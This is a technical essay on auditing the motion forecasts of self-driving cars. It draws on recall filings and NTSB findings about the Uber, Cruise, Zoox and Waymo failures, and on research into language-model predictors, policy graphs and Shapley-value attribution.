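Cruise listed the conditions for the failure: the software first detects both sections of the bus, the rear section then fully hides the front, and the bus slows down close to the car within a few seconds. It also traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023. If Cruise was right, an auditor should find that the failure disappears when the front section stays visible, when the bus has only one section, or when the car runs the previous release.

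### What the Uber car recorded in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and used the car's data to reconstruct how its software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
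| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travels along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travels along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Travels along the car's own lane |

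Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated the woman as a new object, although it tracked her for more than five seconds. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and even then it predicted a bicycle travelling along the lane, while she was walking across it. By design, the software then suppressed braking for a second.

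Besides the problems with the forecast, the NTSB found that the car's human operator had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and that Uber had an inadequate safety culture.

The NTSB gave the simplest explanation of the forecast, which is that Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks. This is true, but a developer who acted on it alone might add a category for jaywalkers and still let the software discard an object's history whenever its classification changed. That loss needed a separate fix, because the software could sometimes use a person's observed velocity to forecast a crossing away from a crosswalk if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

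According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence about the new software as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the lost tracking history had mattered. Besides changing how the software used that history, Uber had removed the one-second suppression of braking, allowed the brakes to come on more abruptly and made other changes. An engineer would have to run the old software with only its use of tracking history changed to isolate that effect.

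### Newer failures, and one that came back

On 8 April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the fault arose when another vehicle moved slowly out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. The robotaxi could predict with too much confidence that the vehicle would keep moving, plan its path based on that prediction, and fail to respond in time.

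Zoox suspended all driverless driving. Two days later, simulation and analysis indicated that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, so Zoox resumed driving in areas with lower maximum speeds. It confirmed the root cause a day after that. Knowing the conditions under which the fault occurred was enough for Zoox to decide where to drive before it knew the cause. But the safety of that decision depended on the simulation. If the fault had also occurred at 38 mph in a layout that nobody had simulated, Zoox would have returned vehicles to roads where it could still happen.

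A Waymo failure later in 2025 is harder to diagnose. Its robotaxis stopped for school buses, then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a 20 August release that changed how the software predicted other road users' intended behaviour. After the change, the software sometimes inferred that the robotaxi was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it to clear the road. Waymo updated the whole fleet by 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

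On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin again passed a school bus with its stop arms out. The NTSB found that this time the car had stopped and asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the worker had answered "No". To a bystander, the violation would have looked like the earlier ones, even though this one followed a person's wrong answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The repair may have failed, or other faults may produce the same behaviour. An auditor who grouped the incidents by what the car did could not tell which was the case.

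### Five requirements

These cases suggest what an auditor should ask for.

1. The car should store each forecast when it makes it, with the alternatives, their probabilities and any stated reason. Someone who writes the reason after a crash already knows what it has to account for. Ordinary slips creep in as well: in its filing on the pickup, Waymo dated its Safety Board's decision to February 2023, ten months before the collisions.
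2. Another engineer should be able to reproduce the forecast and the explanation from the stored inputs and the same software version. If the model draws random numbers, the car has to store those too. In the Tempe case, the NTSB relied on Uber for the playback of the sensor data.
3. Every reason should point to the inputs behind it, and the record should show whether the car measured them or inferred them. It should also show what the software discarded, or an investigator looking at the Tempe data might assume that five seconds of tracking had gone into the forecast.
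4. The explanation should include a counterfactual that someone can test: a change to the scene that would alter the forecast, and preferably one that wouldn't. Changing one thing at a time makes the result much easier to interpret.
5. It should state which other situations the failure covers. The auditor can then test cases just inside and just outside that boundary, such as 42 mph and 38 mph for the Zoox fault.

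A planner's six fields meet few of these requirements. "Left lane change, 2 to 4 seconds from now, probability 0.9" may be all a planner needs, but an auditor can't tell from it which inputs mattered. Attributions would help with the third requirement but couldn't replace the test in the fourth.

### One forecast or thousands

An auditor can't detect some faults from a single case. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 0.95 to a car pulling out, and the car stops. The predictor may have been overconfident, as Zoox concluded about its own software, or this may have been one of the 5% of cases in which a well-calibrated predictor would also be wrong. To find out, the auditor has to collect many forecasts of about 0.95 and count how often they came true.

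An intention-aware policy graph summarises behaviour over many scenes. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) built one from 830 recorded drives in the public nuScenes dataset. Their graph covers the ego vehicle's behaviour, not forecasts of other road users. Each drive is about 20 seconds long, with two frames per second.

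They first reduced each frame to eleven simple features, such as whether the car's speed was low, medium or high, and whether a pedestrian or crosswalk was in front of it. Each combination of feature values is a state, represented by a point in the graph. They also labelled what the car did next, such as braking or turning left. Each link between points represents one of these actions and has a probability that the car takes that action and ends up in the next state, estimated from how often it did so in the recordings.

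The researchers then wrote a list of "desires". Each one is a set of states together with the actions that fulfil the desire there. Letting a pedestrian cross, for instance, means braking or stopping in a state with a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead. The strength of an intention in state s is the total probability of all paths from s that end with the desire fulfilled:

I(s) = sum of the probabilities of all paths from s that fulfil the desire

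In an invented graph, the car goes from s to a crosswalk with a pedestrian 60% of the time and brakes there 80% of the time, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Montese and colleagues attribute an intention only at 0.5 or above, so the car doesn't count as intending to let the pedestrian cross. If the other 40% of paths lead to an empty street, and a tenth of those then reach the same crosswalk state, they add 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.032. The total rises to 0.512, and the car now counts as having the intention. A few extra recordings could cause this change.

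An auditor can use the graph to find out what the car intends in a given state, why it would take a given action there, and how it would fulfil an intention. Across the whole dataset, Montese and colleagues could attribute at least one intention to the car 75.7% of the time, and the car went on to fulfil the intention with a probability of 92.0%. For unsafe desires, such as ignoring a stop sign, the figures were 6.2% and 85.9%. In the night scenes, the car never showed an intention either to approach or to ignore a stop sign. An auditor could then investigate whether the car's vision is weak at night or whether, as the researchers suggest may be the case, the night scenes came from places without stop signs or had faulty labels.

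The answers about single moments were less convincing. In one scene, another car cut in and forced the ego vehicle to brake. The graph's explanation for the braking was to change lane to the left, with a 0.200 probability of raising that intention by 0.008. Avoiding a collision was the obvious reason, but the graph couldn't return it because it wasn't in the list of desires. In the same scene, the intention to change lanes appeared later than the manoeuvre, which the researchers traced to a lane divider missing from the dataset's map.

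A policy graph is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the behaviour of another. Montese and colleagues built theirs without looking inside the driving software, which is useful to an outside auditor who has no access to it. But two quite different programs that drove the same way would produce the same graph, so an auditor can't tell from it which inputs either program used. Formal verification of a small decision tree avoids this problem because the auditor checks the model that makes the forecast. The policy graph is also limited by its features. A pickup towed at an angle would probably count as "objects nearby: yes", as would every other moving car in front of the ego vehicle.

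Auditors could build similar summaries of forecasts, for example by counting how often a predictor expected a towed vehicle to straighten up and how often the vehicle did. For the Phoenix collisions, they would have needed to know to count forecasts for towed vehicles.

### What standards and recall forms ask for

In their 2024 review, Kuznietsov and colleagues found no standard that explicitly addressed data-driven AI in automated driving. The closest fit for a wrong forecast was ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough at its task. It requires numerical acceptance criteria or validation targets for each hazard, but Kuznietsov and colleagues noted that it doesn't define these for AI. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, was still a draft at the time. It was published in December 2024 and calls for an argument, backed by evidence,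 that the AI is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is also built around a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence.

IEEE 2846 deals most directly with other road users. Developers who follow it have to state what they assume those road users might reasonably do, such as how hard the car in front might brake. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that logs events such as when the system is switched on or asks the driver to take over.

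A developer can meet a numerical target, state an assumption about braking or install such a recorder without explaining any forecast. Explanations could be part of the evidence in a safety case, though, alongside tests and driving records. But an auditor shouldn't expect a developer to explain why a predictor expected a pickup to move just by complying with these documents.

The US recall form has a field for something close to an explanation, headed "Description of the Cause", but the companies made little use of it.

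| Recall | What the software got wrong | Entry under cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise, 2023 | Expected a slowing bus to keep moving | Not reported |
| Waymo, 2024 | Misjudged the motion of a towed pickup | Not reported |
| Zoox, 2025 | Was too confident that a car would pull out | A restatement of the defect |
| Waymo, 2025 | Concluded that it was in the way of a priority vehicle | Blank |

Some of the missing information is elsewhere on the forms. Cruise's description of the defect is a decent causal explanation, but Waymo's account of the pickup mainly describes the vehicle that the predictor got wrong. A regulator could require companies to fill in the field and attach the test that confirmed the cause, which would not take a new kind of technology.

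### SafeX, and the case for relying on statistics

Kuznietsov and colleagues argue that regulators need transparency to audit and certify self-driving systems. They describe explanation methods that include models people can understand directly, simpler surrogate models, monitors that check a model, additional explanations of its output, and validation that helps engineers find its faults. They propose SafeX, a conceptual framework that combines such methods within a self-driving system to give users explanations and help keep the AI safe.

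For the towed pickup, a monitor might have been the most useful part. If the predictor kept forecasting a move to the left that didn't happen, the monitor could have detected the repeated error and signaled the planner to keep its distance. It wouldn't have needed to explain anything, because it would only have compared forecasts with outcomes.

Sceptics can argue that testing and statistics are enough for the whole safety case, because people want to know how often the cars crash and how badly, and an explanation is only indirect evidence about that. Waymo makes this kind of argument at the end of its blog post on the pickup, where it reports that it had driven over 10 million fully autonomous miles and that its research had found significantly fewer police-reported and injury-causing crashes than with human drivers. If that research is sound, the fleet could be safer than human drivers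 even if nobody can explain any of its predictor's forecasts.

This argument is strong for the fleet as a whole but weaker for deciding whether a particular repair has worked. The two Phoenix collisions can be counted as one encounter in 10 million miles. If crashes of a given kind happen independently and at a constant rate, then after n miles without one, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. To show from road miles alone that the rate had fallen below one in 10 million, Waymo would have needed 30 million miles without a repeat, three times the distance it had driven by then. A larger fleet covers the distance sooner, but the software may change in the meantime. For example, Waymo released the software behind the school-bus failures on 20 August 2025 and began replacing it on 5 November.

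Simulation avoids the wait. A developer can generate thousands of towed vehicles at different angles and count the collisions, without a theory of how the predictor works internally. Zoox's quick work on its 40 mph limit supports this approach. But someone still has to choose to simulate towed vehicles with a steered rear axle rather than tow trucks in turn lanes. That choice depends on a view of what caused the failure, which the counterfactual tests above can check. So the most useful explanations for an auditor are probably those that determine what to test, and the tests then provide most of the evidence.

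The school-bus inquiry raises the same issue. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Citations cover only the violations that somebody recorded and penalised, and a period without them doesn't show what caused the incidents after the repair. NHTSA wants to establish those causes as well as whether the repair was adequate.

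## Language models that predict a vehicle's motion and state reasons

Auditors have to work out the reasons behind most forecasts themselves, so a predictor that states its reasons is attractive. In *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2025) say that chain of thought, the text a language model writes before its answer, adds "a new layer of transparency" to forecasts. LC-LLM, the model behind the motorway scene, is a good test of this claim because Peng and colleagues published the rules that produced the reasons in its training data.

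### How LC-LLM makes a forecast

A program first describes the scene around the target vehicle in text. A fixed opening gives the model's role, the coordinate system and the answer format. The rest gives the number of lanes, whether the target is in the leftmost, middle or rightmost lane, and the target's type, velocity and positions over the last two seconds. It also lists the type, speed and distance of up to eight neighbours (ahead, behind, and to the front, side and rear on the left and right).

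*Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025) includes a prompt in nearly the same format. It describes a vehicle moving forward at 78.52 km/h and to the left at 2.05 km/h, and lists its six past positions, 0.4 seconds apart, from (−41.30, −0.79) to (0.0, 0.0). The model has to infer from these numbers that the vehicle has drifted 79 centimetres to the left in two seconds.

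Language models are not naturally good at predicting a vehicle's motion. *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison in which open-source models captured high-level intent but were numerically imprecise. Peng and colleagues saw something similar when they tested Llama-2-13B-chat, Meta's open 13-billion-parameter model, before training it on traffic data. Its predictions of forward position were typically off by 63 metres. Its average F1 score for manoeuvres, which combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of real cases it identified, was 0.21. Choosing at random between left, right and straight on would score about 0.33.

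Fine-tuning brought the F1 score up to 0.97 and the forward error down to 0.66 metres. Peng and colleagues left the original weights alone and trained small additional matrices, which took 11 hours on eight GPUs. Each training example pairs a scene with a reference answer that has four parts, always in the same order:

1. notable features, such as a slower vehicle ahead
2. a potential behaviour, such as "Change to the left lane for overtaking"
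3. the intention, as a number for keeping the lane, changing left or changing right
4. the trajectory, as one position for each of the next four seconds

Training minimises the usual loss for a language model:

L = −Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, scene)

Here tᵢ is the i-th token (a word or part of one) of the reference answer, and P is the probability the model assigns to it given the scene and the earlier tokens. A token in a stated reason therefore counts as much as a token in a coordinate, and the formula rewards the model for reproducing the reference text, regardless of what the forecast depended on.

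LC-LLM writes the behaviour before the intention, and a behaviour such as "Change to the left lane for overtaking" already contains the intention. An engineer who measured the model's confidence at the intention line would therefore probably find it close to 100%, even if the model had been almost as likely to write a different behaviour.

### Accuracy on the motorway, and what the reasoning text adds

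Peng and colleagues used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways with about 110,000 vehicles and 5,600 complete lane changes. They trained on the first 50 of its 60 recordings and tested on the other ten. They drew 144,000 training samples and 24,000 test samples, in equal thirds for left changes, right changes and lane keeping. The lane-change samples were spread evenly over the four seconds before the vehicle changed lanes. They also trained two predictors that don't use language, an LSTM (an older type of network for sequences) and a transformer.

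| Time before the lane change | F1, LSTM | F1, transformer | F1, LC-LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 s | 93.1% | 93.8% | 98.5% |
| 1 to 2 s | 91.3% | 91.7% | 98.9% |
| 2 to 3 s | 84.9% | 86.2% | 98.1% |
| 3 to 4 s | 74.0% | 79.0% | 93.0% |
| All | 85.9% | 87.7% | 97.1% |

LC-LLM's advantage is largest for predictions three to four seconds ahead, when most vehicles have barely moved sideways and the surrounding vehicles are the main clue. This is a strong result, but the test contains fewer distinct lane changes than its sample count suggests. The training and test sets together contain 112,000 lane-change samples from at most 5,600 lane changes, so each lane change appears about 20 times on average.

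The equal thirds also make the test easier than a real motorway, where lane changes are rare. The vehicles in highD covered 45,000 km, which at an assumed 100 km/h is about 1.6 million seconds of driving. The four seconds before each lane change add up to 22,400 seconds, or 1.4% of that time. LC-LLM wrongly forecast a lane change in 3.3% of the lane-keeping samples. At those rates, only about three in ten of its forecast lane changes would happen. The model would also give reasons for the other seven, and a reason such as "slower truck ahead, left front free" could be true even if the driver stays behind the truck.

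Peng and colleagues tested the parts of their design by starting with a version that received only the target's own state, then adding the map, the surrounding vehicles and finally the reasoning text. Together, the three additions reduced sideways error by 10.64% and forward error by 29.57%. They describe the surrounding vehicles as crucial and report a notable further gain from the reasoning text, but they show that gain only in a chart.

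Even a clear gain from training LC-LLM to write reasons wouldn't show that its forecasts depend on those reasons. In another experiment, training the model to predict the trajectory as well as the intention raised the F1 score for intentions from 94.8% to 97.1%. LC-LLM writes the intention before the trajectory, so the written trajectory can't have affected the intention, and the additional task must have improved the model during training. Learning to write reasons might help in the same way, even if the written reasons had no effect on the forecast. A simple check would be to train a version that writes its reasons after the forecast and see whether the gain disappears.

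### Reasons labelled in hindsight

Nobody asked the drivers in highD why they changed lanes. A program wrote the reference reasons from the recordings, using these rules for the notable features:

- Sideways movement counts as significant above 1.5 km/h.
- Forward acceleration counts as high above 0.4 m/s².
- The vehicles ahead, to the left front and to the right front each count as "free" if they are faster than the target and "blocked" if they are slower.
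- A truck ahead counts if it is within 100 metres.
- The target being a truck counts only if the recorded vehicle went on to change to the right.

All but the last of these rules use only what is happening at the time of the forecast. The behaviour label also depends on what the vehicle did next. For example, if a car is in the middle lane behind a slower one and is neither accelerating nor braking hard, the same scene can get any of three labels, depending on what the car does next.

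| What the car did next | Reference behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Moved left | "Change to the left lane for overtaking" |
| Moved right | "Change to the right lane for overtaking" |
| Stayed in its lane | "Following and keep lane" |

If a driver moved right to reach an exit, the rules would give "overtaking" as the reason because a slower car was in front. Lane changes that fit none of the rules get the label "irregular" left or right lane change, which doesn't explain why the driver changed lanes.

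The reference labels come from a rule applied in hindsight. They aren't the drivers' reasons, which highD doesn't contain, and they can't be LC-LLM's, because Peng and colleagues needed the labels before they could train it.

Explanations written after the outcome is known omit the uncertainty that a planner needs to know about. If 60 of 100 drivers in the middle-lane scene stay behind the slower car and 40 move left, the program writes 60 confident explanations for staying and 40 for overtaking, all based on the same features and without noting that the driver could have done either. If LC-LLM always writes the most likely text, it will explain why the driver stays and omit the 40% chance of a lane change.

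Under the truck rule, the fact that the target is a truck appears as a feature in the training data only before a right lane change. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would mention the truck only when it was, in effect, already predicting a move to the right. The forecast would therefore determine the stated reason, even though the reason comes first in the text.

### What a score of 97.2 measures

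To measure the quality of LC-LLM's reasoning, Peng and colleagues compared it by hand with the reference on 100 randomly chosen test samples. They deducted 10 points for a wrong, missing or extra notable feature and 50 for a wrong behaviour. LC-LLM scored 97.2.

If each sample started with 100 points, LC-LLM lost 280 points in total. With b wrong behaviours and f feature errors,

50b + 10f = 280

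This score could come from 28 feature errors and no wrong behaviours, from five wrong behaviours and three feature errors (250 + 30 = 280), or from any of four combinations in between. A model that always gets the behaviour right is considerably better than one that gets it wrong in one scene out of 20, but both would have the same score.

The forecasting results suggest which solution is likely. LC-LLM predicted the wrong intention in about 3% of the test samples, so a random 100 should contain about three such errors. Each behaviour belongs to a single intention, so a wrong intention normally means a wrong behaviour. Three wrong behaviours would leave 13 feature errors. If that is roughly what happened, more than half of the lost points were for wrong forecasts, which were already counted in the F1 score.

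Apart from the truck rule, a short program could get nearly all of the notable features right by comparing numbers in the prompt. LC-LLM's high score shows that it learned to make these comparisons, but it could compare the speeds correctly, state the result, and still base its forecast on the target's sideways drift.

The score also leaves out the free-text explanations, which a passenger would find easiest to read. Peng and colleagues prompt the trained model for these explanations but have no reference text to score them against. They show several examples and take an explanation's agreement with the driving scene as evidence that the model understands the situation. This agreement makes the examples plausible, and perhaps accurate, but it doesn't test whether they are faithful.

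Peng and colleagues also did not score the reasons given in unusual scenes. They built 240 dangerous samples outside the highD data, and in half of them a vehicle accelerates from behind in the lane the target is moving into. The rules for notable features ignore vehicles behind the target, so an explanation that followed the rules perfectly would omit the danger those samples were meant to test.

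### A forecast that can be recalculated

Manzour, Ballardini and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Lane Change Prediction for Near-Crash Scenarios Using Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, object that nobody can trace LC-LLM's forecast back to its inputs. Their own predictor uses a language model only after it has forecast a surrounding vehicle's lane change.

It starts by sorting 12 measurements into named categories. For example, a time to collision below four seconds is high risk, and one above ten seconds is low risk. In the motorway scene, the truck that LC-LLM gave as a reason would count as low risk, and the car behind on the left, which LC-LLM didn't mention, would count as high risk.

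The categories go into a knowledge graph, which stores facts as three-part statements, such as "vehicle 445, lateral acceleration is, left". Training turns every item in the graph into a list of 100 numbers, called an embedding. From these, the predictor estimates how likely each category is before each manoeuvre, then combines the estimates with Bayes' rule:

P(manoeuvre | categories) ∝ P(manoeuvre) × P(category 1 | manoeuvre) × … × P(category 12 | manoeuvre)

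The following example uses invented numbers and only two categories, and it assumes that the three manoeuvres are equally likely to begin with.

| | Left change | Keep lane | Right change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a high-risk vehicle ahead | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability of moving straight | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Share of the total | 55% | 27% | 18% |

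The straight motion favours keeping the lane, but the risk ahead outweighs it, so the forecast is a left lane change. An engineer can swap one category for another and recalculate the result. This makes the trace faithful to the predictor's last step, although it doesn't explain why the embeddings gave 0.6 rather than 0.4.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the categories are independent once the manoeuvre is known, but some are not. Time to collision and time headway (how many seconds the target is behind the vehicle in front) both depend on the same gap, so the evidence from one slow truck ahead can be counted twice.

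The predictor trades accuracy for this transparency. In Manzour and colleagues' comparison, its F1 score three to four seconds before an ordinary lane change was 76.0%, against 93.0% for LC-LLM. But it was also trained on 50 dangerous lane changes that the researchers recreated in a simulator. It scored 91.5% on those, while a version trained only on highD scored 50.7%. LC-LLM was also trained only on highD, so it may have the same weakness, and its reasons are all modelled on ordinary lane changes.

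GPT-4 writes the explanation after the forecast is finished. A program sends it the categories, the forecast and the most similar vehicle records from the graph, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Manzour and colleagues argue that the retrieved records make the explanation more reliable and easier to verify. The records can help keep GPT-4 from inventing facts, but they describe other vehicles, which may have changed lanes for different reasons.

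The message to GPT-4 contains the categories and the forecast but not the probabilities from the Bayesian step. Anything GPT-4 outputs about which category mattered most is therefore a guess, although the predictor has already calculated the answer. If the forecast is wrong, GPT-4 will probably still generate a justification for it. Manzour and colleagues show one GPT-4 explanation, which they consider clear and precise, but they don't score any. A template that printed the category with the largest effect would be duller to read but would reflect the predictor's calculation more faithfully.

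*Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) reuses the predictor for the ego vehicle's own decisions. It describes the predictor only up to the Bayesian forecast and does not describe any text output.

### Three million questions and answers

Simple rules can label motorway lane changes, but city traffic has too many kinds of interaction for a short list of rules to cover. *WOMD-Reasoning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write the reasons instead. Its dataset has almost 3 million questions and answers about 63,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Using GPT-4 cost about $12,750. Most of the questions are about facts such as speeds and lanes. About 346,000 concern interactions between the ego vehicle and another road user, and 63,000 concern the ego vehicle's intentions, not those of other drivers.

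A program first turns the map and the recorded motion into text. GPT-4 then checks each interaction in a fixed order. If two vehicles are close and traffic rules govern their movements, it decides which one has to yield. If not, it checks for a conflict between a vehicle and a pedestrian, in which the vehicle should generally yield. It looks for patterns such as overtaking or following only after these checks. This order favours explanations based on traffic rules. If a driver stops at a junction to read a map while another car has priority, GPT-4 will probably label the stop as "yielding".

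The text given to GPT-4 also includes everyone's position and speed three seconds later. In one published example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 8 m/s and accelerating, with a red light facing it and a crosswalk 3 metres ahead. Three seconds later it has travelled 13 metres and slowed to 3 m/s. Since the text already includes the slowdown, GPT-4 only has to find a reason for it. A model trained on GPT-4's answers has to predict what will happen and explain why, without the later positions and speeds.

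Four people checked 1,610 of these answers, whereas the labels for LC-LLM had no human check. They accepted 91.99% overall, 91.03% of those about interactions and 87.50% of those about intentions. If the error rate for interactions holds across the dataset, about 31,000 answers about interactions are wrong. The figure for intentions may be quite imprecise, because a sample proportional to the dataset would contain only about 35 answers about intentions.

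Li and colleagues asked the judges whether each response included the correct answer, so a response could pass even if it also contained a false statement. The judges could check answers about speed against the recording, but when a question asked why a driver waited, they could only decide whether the reason fitted what they saw.

*WaymoQA* (2025) contains 35,000 human-written questions and answers. Its test questions are multiple choice with a fixed answer key, which makes scoring easy, but the people who wrote the answers could still only infer the drivers' motives.

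The generated answers may still be useful. Li and colleagues trained a model called Motion-LLaVA on the dataset and fed its answers about interactions into an existing motion predictor. The predictor's minFDE and miss rate both fell by about 7%. They also added new network layers to process the text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the content of the answers.

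Asking about visible facts avoids some of the guesswork. *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) has a model judge from camera images whether another vehicle's turn signal, brake lights or hazard lights are on, with "unsure" as an option. A predictor that received these answers could use the turn signal in its prediction, so the explanation "The van will merge because it is indicating" could be faithful to how the predictor worked. An auditor could check the video to see whether the van was indicating.

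### Reasons traced through a causal graph

In *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026), Manzour and several of the same colleagues return to the problem of overlapping measurements. Their predictor takes 47 categories and learns a graph of which ones influence which. For example, the speeds of two vehicles determine how fast one is gaining on the other, which affects the time to collision, which may affect the lane change. The explanation follows this chain, so a slow truck no longer has to appear as several separate reasons. It also covers why the other two manoeuvres have less support.

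The reasons come from the same learned model that calculates the probability of each manoeuvre. The researchers restricted what this model could learn by blocking impossible causal links, such as one from a future lane change to a present speed. They used a language model only for advice on these restrictions. For example, they asked it whether traffic density causes rush hour or the other way round, then made the decision themselves.

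The predictor's average F1 score is above 95% in the three seconds before the vehicle reaches the lane marking. To check the explanations, the researchers change one category in the learned model and measure the effect on the forecast. They then test whether the effect is stable. Replacing the category with random values should remove the effect, while adding an unrelated random variable or omitting some of the data should barely change it.

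These are much better checks than comparing sentences with labels, but the researchers don't claim to have found the real causes of lane changes. For instance, drivers in a hurry close in on the vehicle ahead and overtake sooner. The recordings contain no measure of hurry, so a short time to collision could look like a stronger cause than it is. The effect could pass all three stability tests because none of them accounts for hurry.

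## Measuring which road users and features a predictor relied on

Most motion predictors output trajectories and probabilities without reasons. An attribution summarises tests, such as deleting the tow truck from the Phoenix scene, as one number for each road user or feature. A fair number is hard to work out because the effect of removing one car often depends on which other cars are still there.

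### Sharing out an error between two cars

Suppose a target vehicle is catching up with car A, which is catching up with a slower car B. An engineer runs the predictor with both cars, with only A, with only B, and with neither, and records its average displacement error (ADE) each time.

| Neighbours in the input | ADE |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 2.0 m |
| A only | 0.8 m |
| B only | 1.0 m |
| A and B | 0.6 m |

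Removing car A from the full scene raises the error by 0.4 metres, and removing car B raises it by 0.2 metres. Removing both raises it by 1.4 metres, more than the 0.6 metres the separate effects add up to. Either slow car is enough to make the predictor expect the target to slow down, so most of each car's effect appears only when the other car is also removed.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. It averages a player's contribution over every group that the player could join:

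φᵢ = Σ [ 1 / (n × C(n−1, |S|)) ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), summed over every group S that leaves out i

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the size of the group, C(n−1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size, and v(S) is how well the predictor does with only the inputs in S. If v is the error with a minus sign, a positive φ means that the input reduced the error. With two cars, each car can join either an empty scene or the other car, and both cases have a weight of ½:

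φ_A = ½ × (2.0 − 0.8) + ½ × (1.0 − 0.6) = 0.8 metres

φ_B = ½ × (2.0 − 1.0) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6 metres

The two values add up to the full 1.4 metres. The price is computation, since ten neighbours already give 1,024 combinations.

These numbers describe the forecast's error, not the forecast itself. If adding a car moved the forecast from one metre left of the true path to one metre right of it, the error would stay the same and the car would score zero, although the forecast had moved two metres. An engineer who wants to know what the forecast depended on, rather than what improved it, has to measure how far the forecast moves.

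### Predictors that made little use of their neighbours

In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) applied Shapley values to predictors whose designers said they modelled interactions between road users. They measured the contribution of the target's own past by comparing it with that of a stationary target, and each neighbour's contribution by comparing the scene with and without that neighbour. Because these predictors represent a scene as a graph, removing a neighbour only required cutting its link to the target.

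Most neighbours have no influence at any given moment, so averaging over all of them would obscure the influence of the one that does. Makansi and colleagues therefore calculated a "social interaction score" by taking the highest neighbour value in each scene and averaging those values across the dataset. As a control, they added a random road user from another time or scene, which should not affect a good predictor's output.

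The study used three popular datasets: ETH-UCY, with 1,536 pedestrians; the Stanford Drone Dataset, with over 11,000 pedestrians, cyclists, cars and others on a campus; and nuScenes, with driving data from Boston and Singapore. On all three, the target's own past accounted for nearly all of the predictors' performance. The social interaction score was close to zero, and the real neighbours contributed about as much as the random ones.

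A fourth dataset, of professional basketball games, gave a different result. Removing the other players and the ball raised the average error of a predictor called Trajectron++ from 4.86 to 6.62, and its final error from 5.31 to 8.98. On nuScenes, removing the neighbours had left both errors unchanged to two decimal places. Trajectron++ could evidently learn interactions, but had learned almost nothing useful about them from the traffic data.

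Drivers in Boston may still influence each other. Makansi and colleagues point out that a predictor may have failed to learn an influence that exists. The target's past motion can also already reflect that influence. For example, if a car has been braking behind a slow truck for a second, its own speed shows much of the truck's effect. The result still matters to an auditor, because "it expects the car to brake for the truck" would have been a poor description of these predictors even when the forecast was right.

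### Deleting the road users that shouldn't matter

A year later, in *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) instead looked for road users that a predictor should ignore. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and both their labels and their forecasts concern the ego vehicle's path, not another vehicle's.

Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every road user that influenced the ego vehicle's driver at any time. A road user counted as relevant if at least one of the five marked it, because the researchers wanted to be sure that the rest were irrelevant. Even so, only 13% of road users on average counted as relevant. All five labellers agreed on most of these, but 24% were marked by only one.

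The researchers then deleted road users and measured how much each scene's minADE changed, in either direction:

average change = (1/n) Σ |minADE after deletion − minADE before|

Deleting every irrelevant road user raised the average minADE of a predictor called MultiPath++ only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because increases in some scenes nearly cancelled decreases in others. Averaging the absolute change per scene avoids this cancellation and gives 0.141 metres. Across six models, this average was between 0.07 and 0.23 metres, or 25% to 38% of the original error. Most scenes barely changed, while a few changed by more than a metre and some by as much as 8 metres. In one example, the predictions after deletion no longer included the right turn that the ego vehicle actually made.

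The averages over all the models show what happened with different deletions.

| Deleted from the scene | Average change in minADE |
| --- | --- |
| All relevant road users | 0.145 m |
| All irrelevant road users | 0.131 m |
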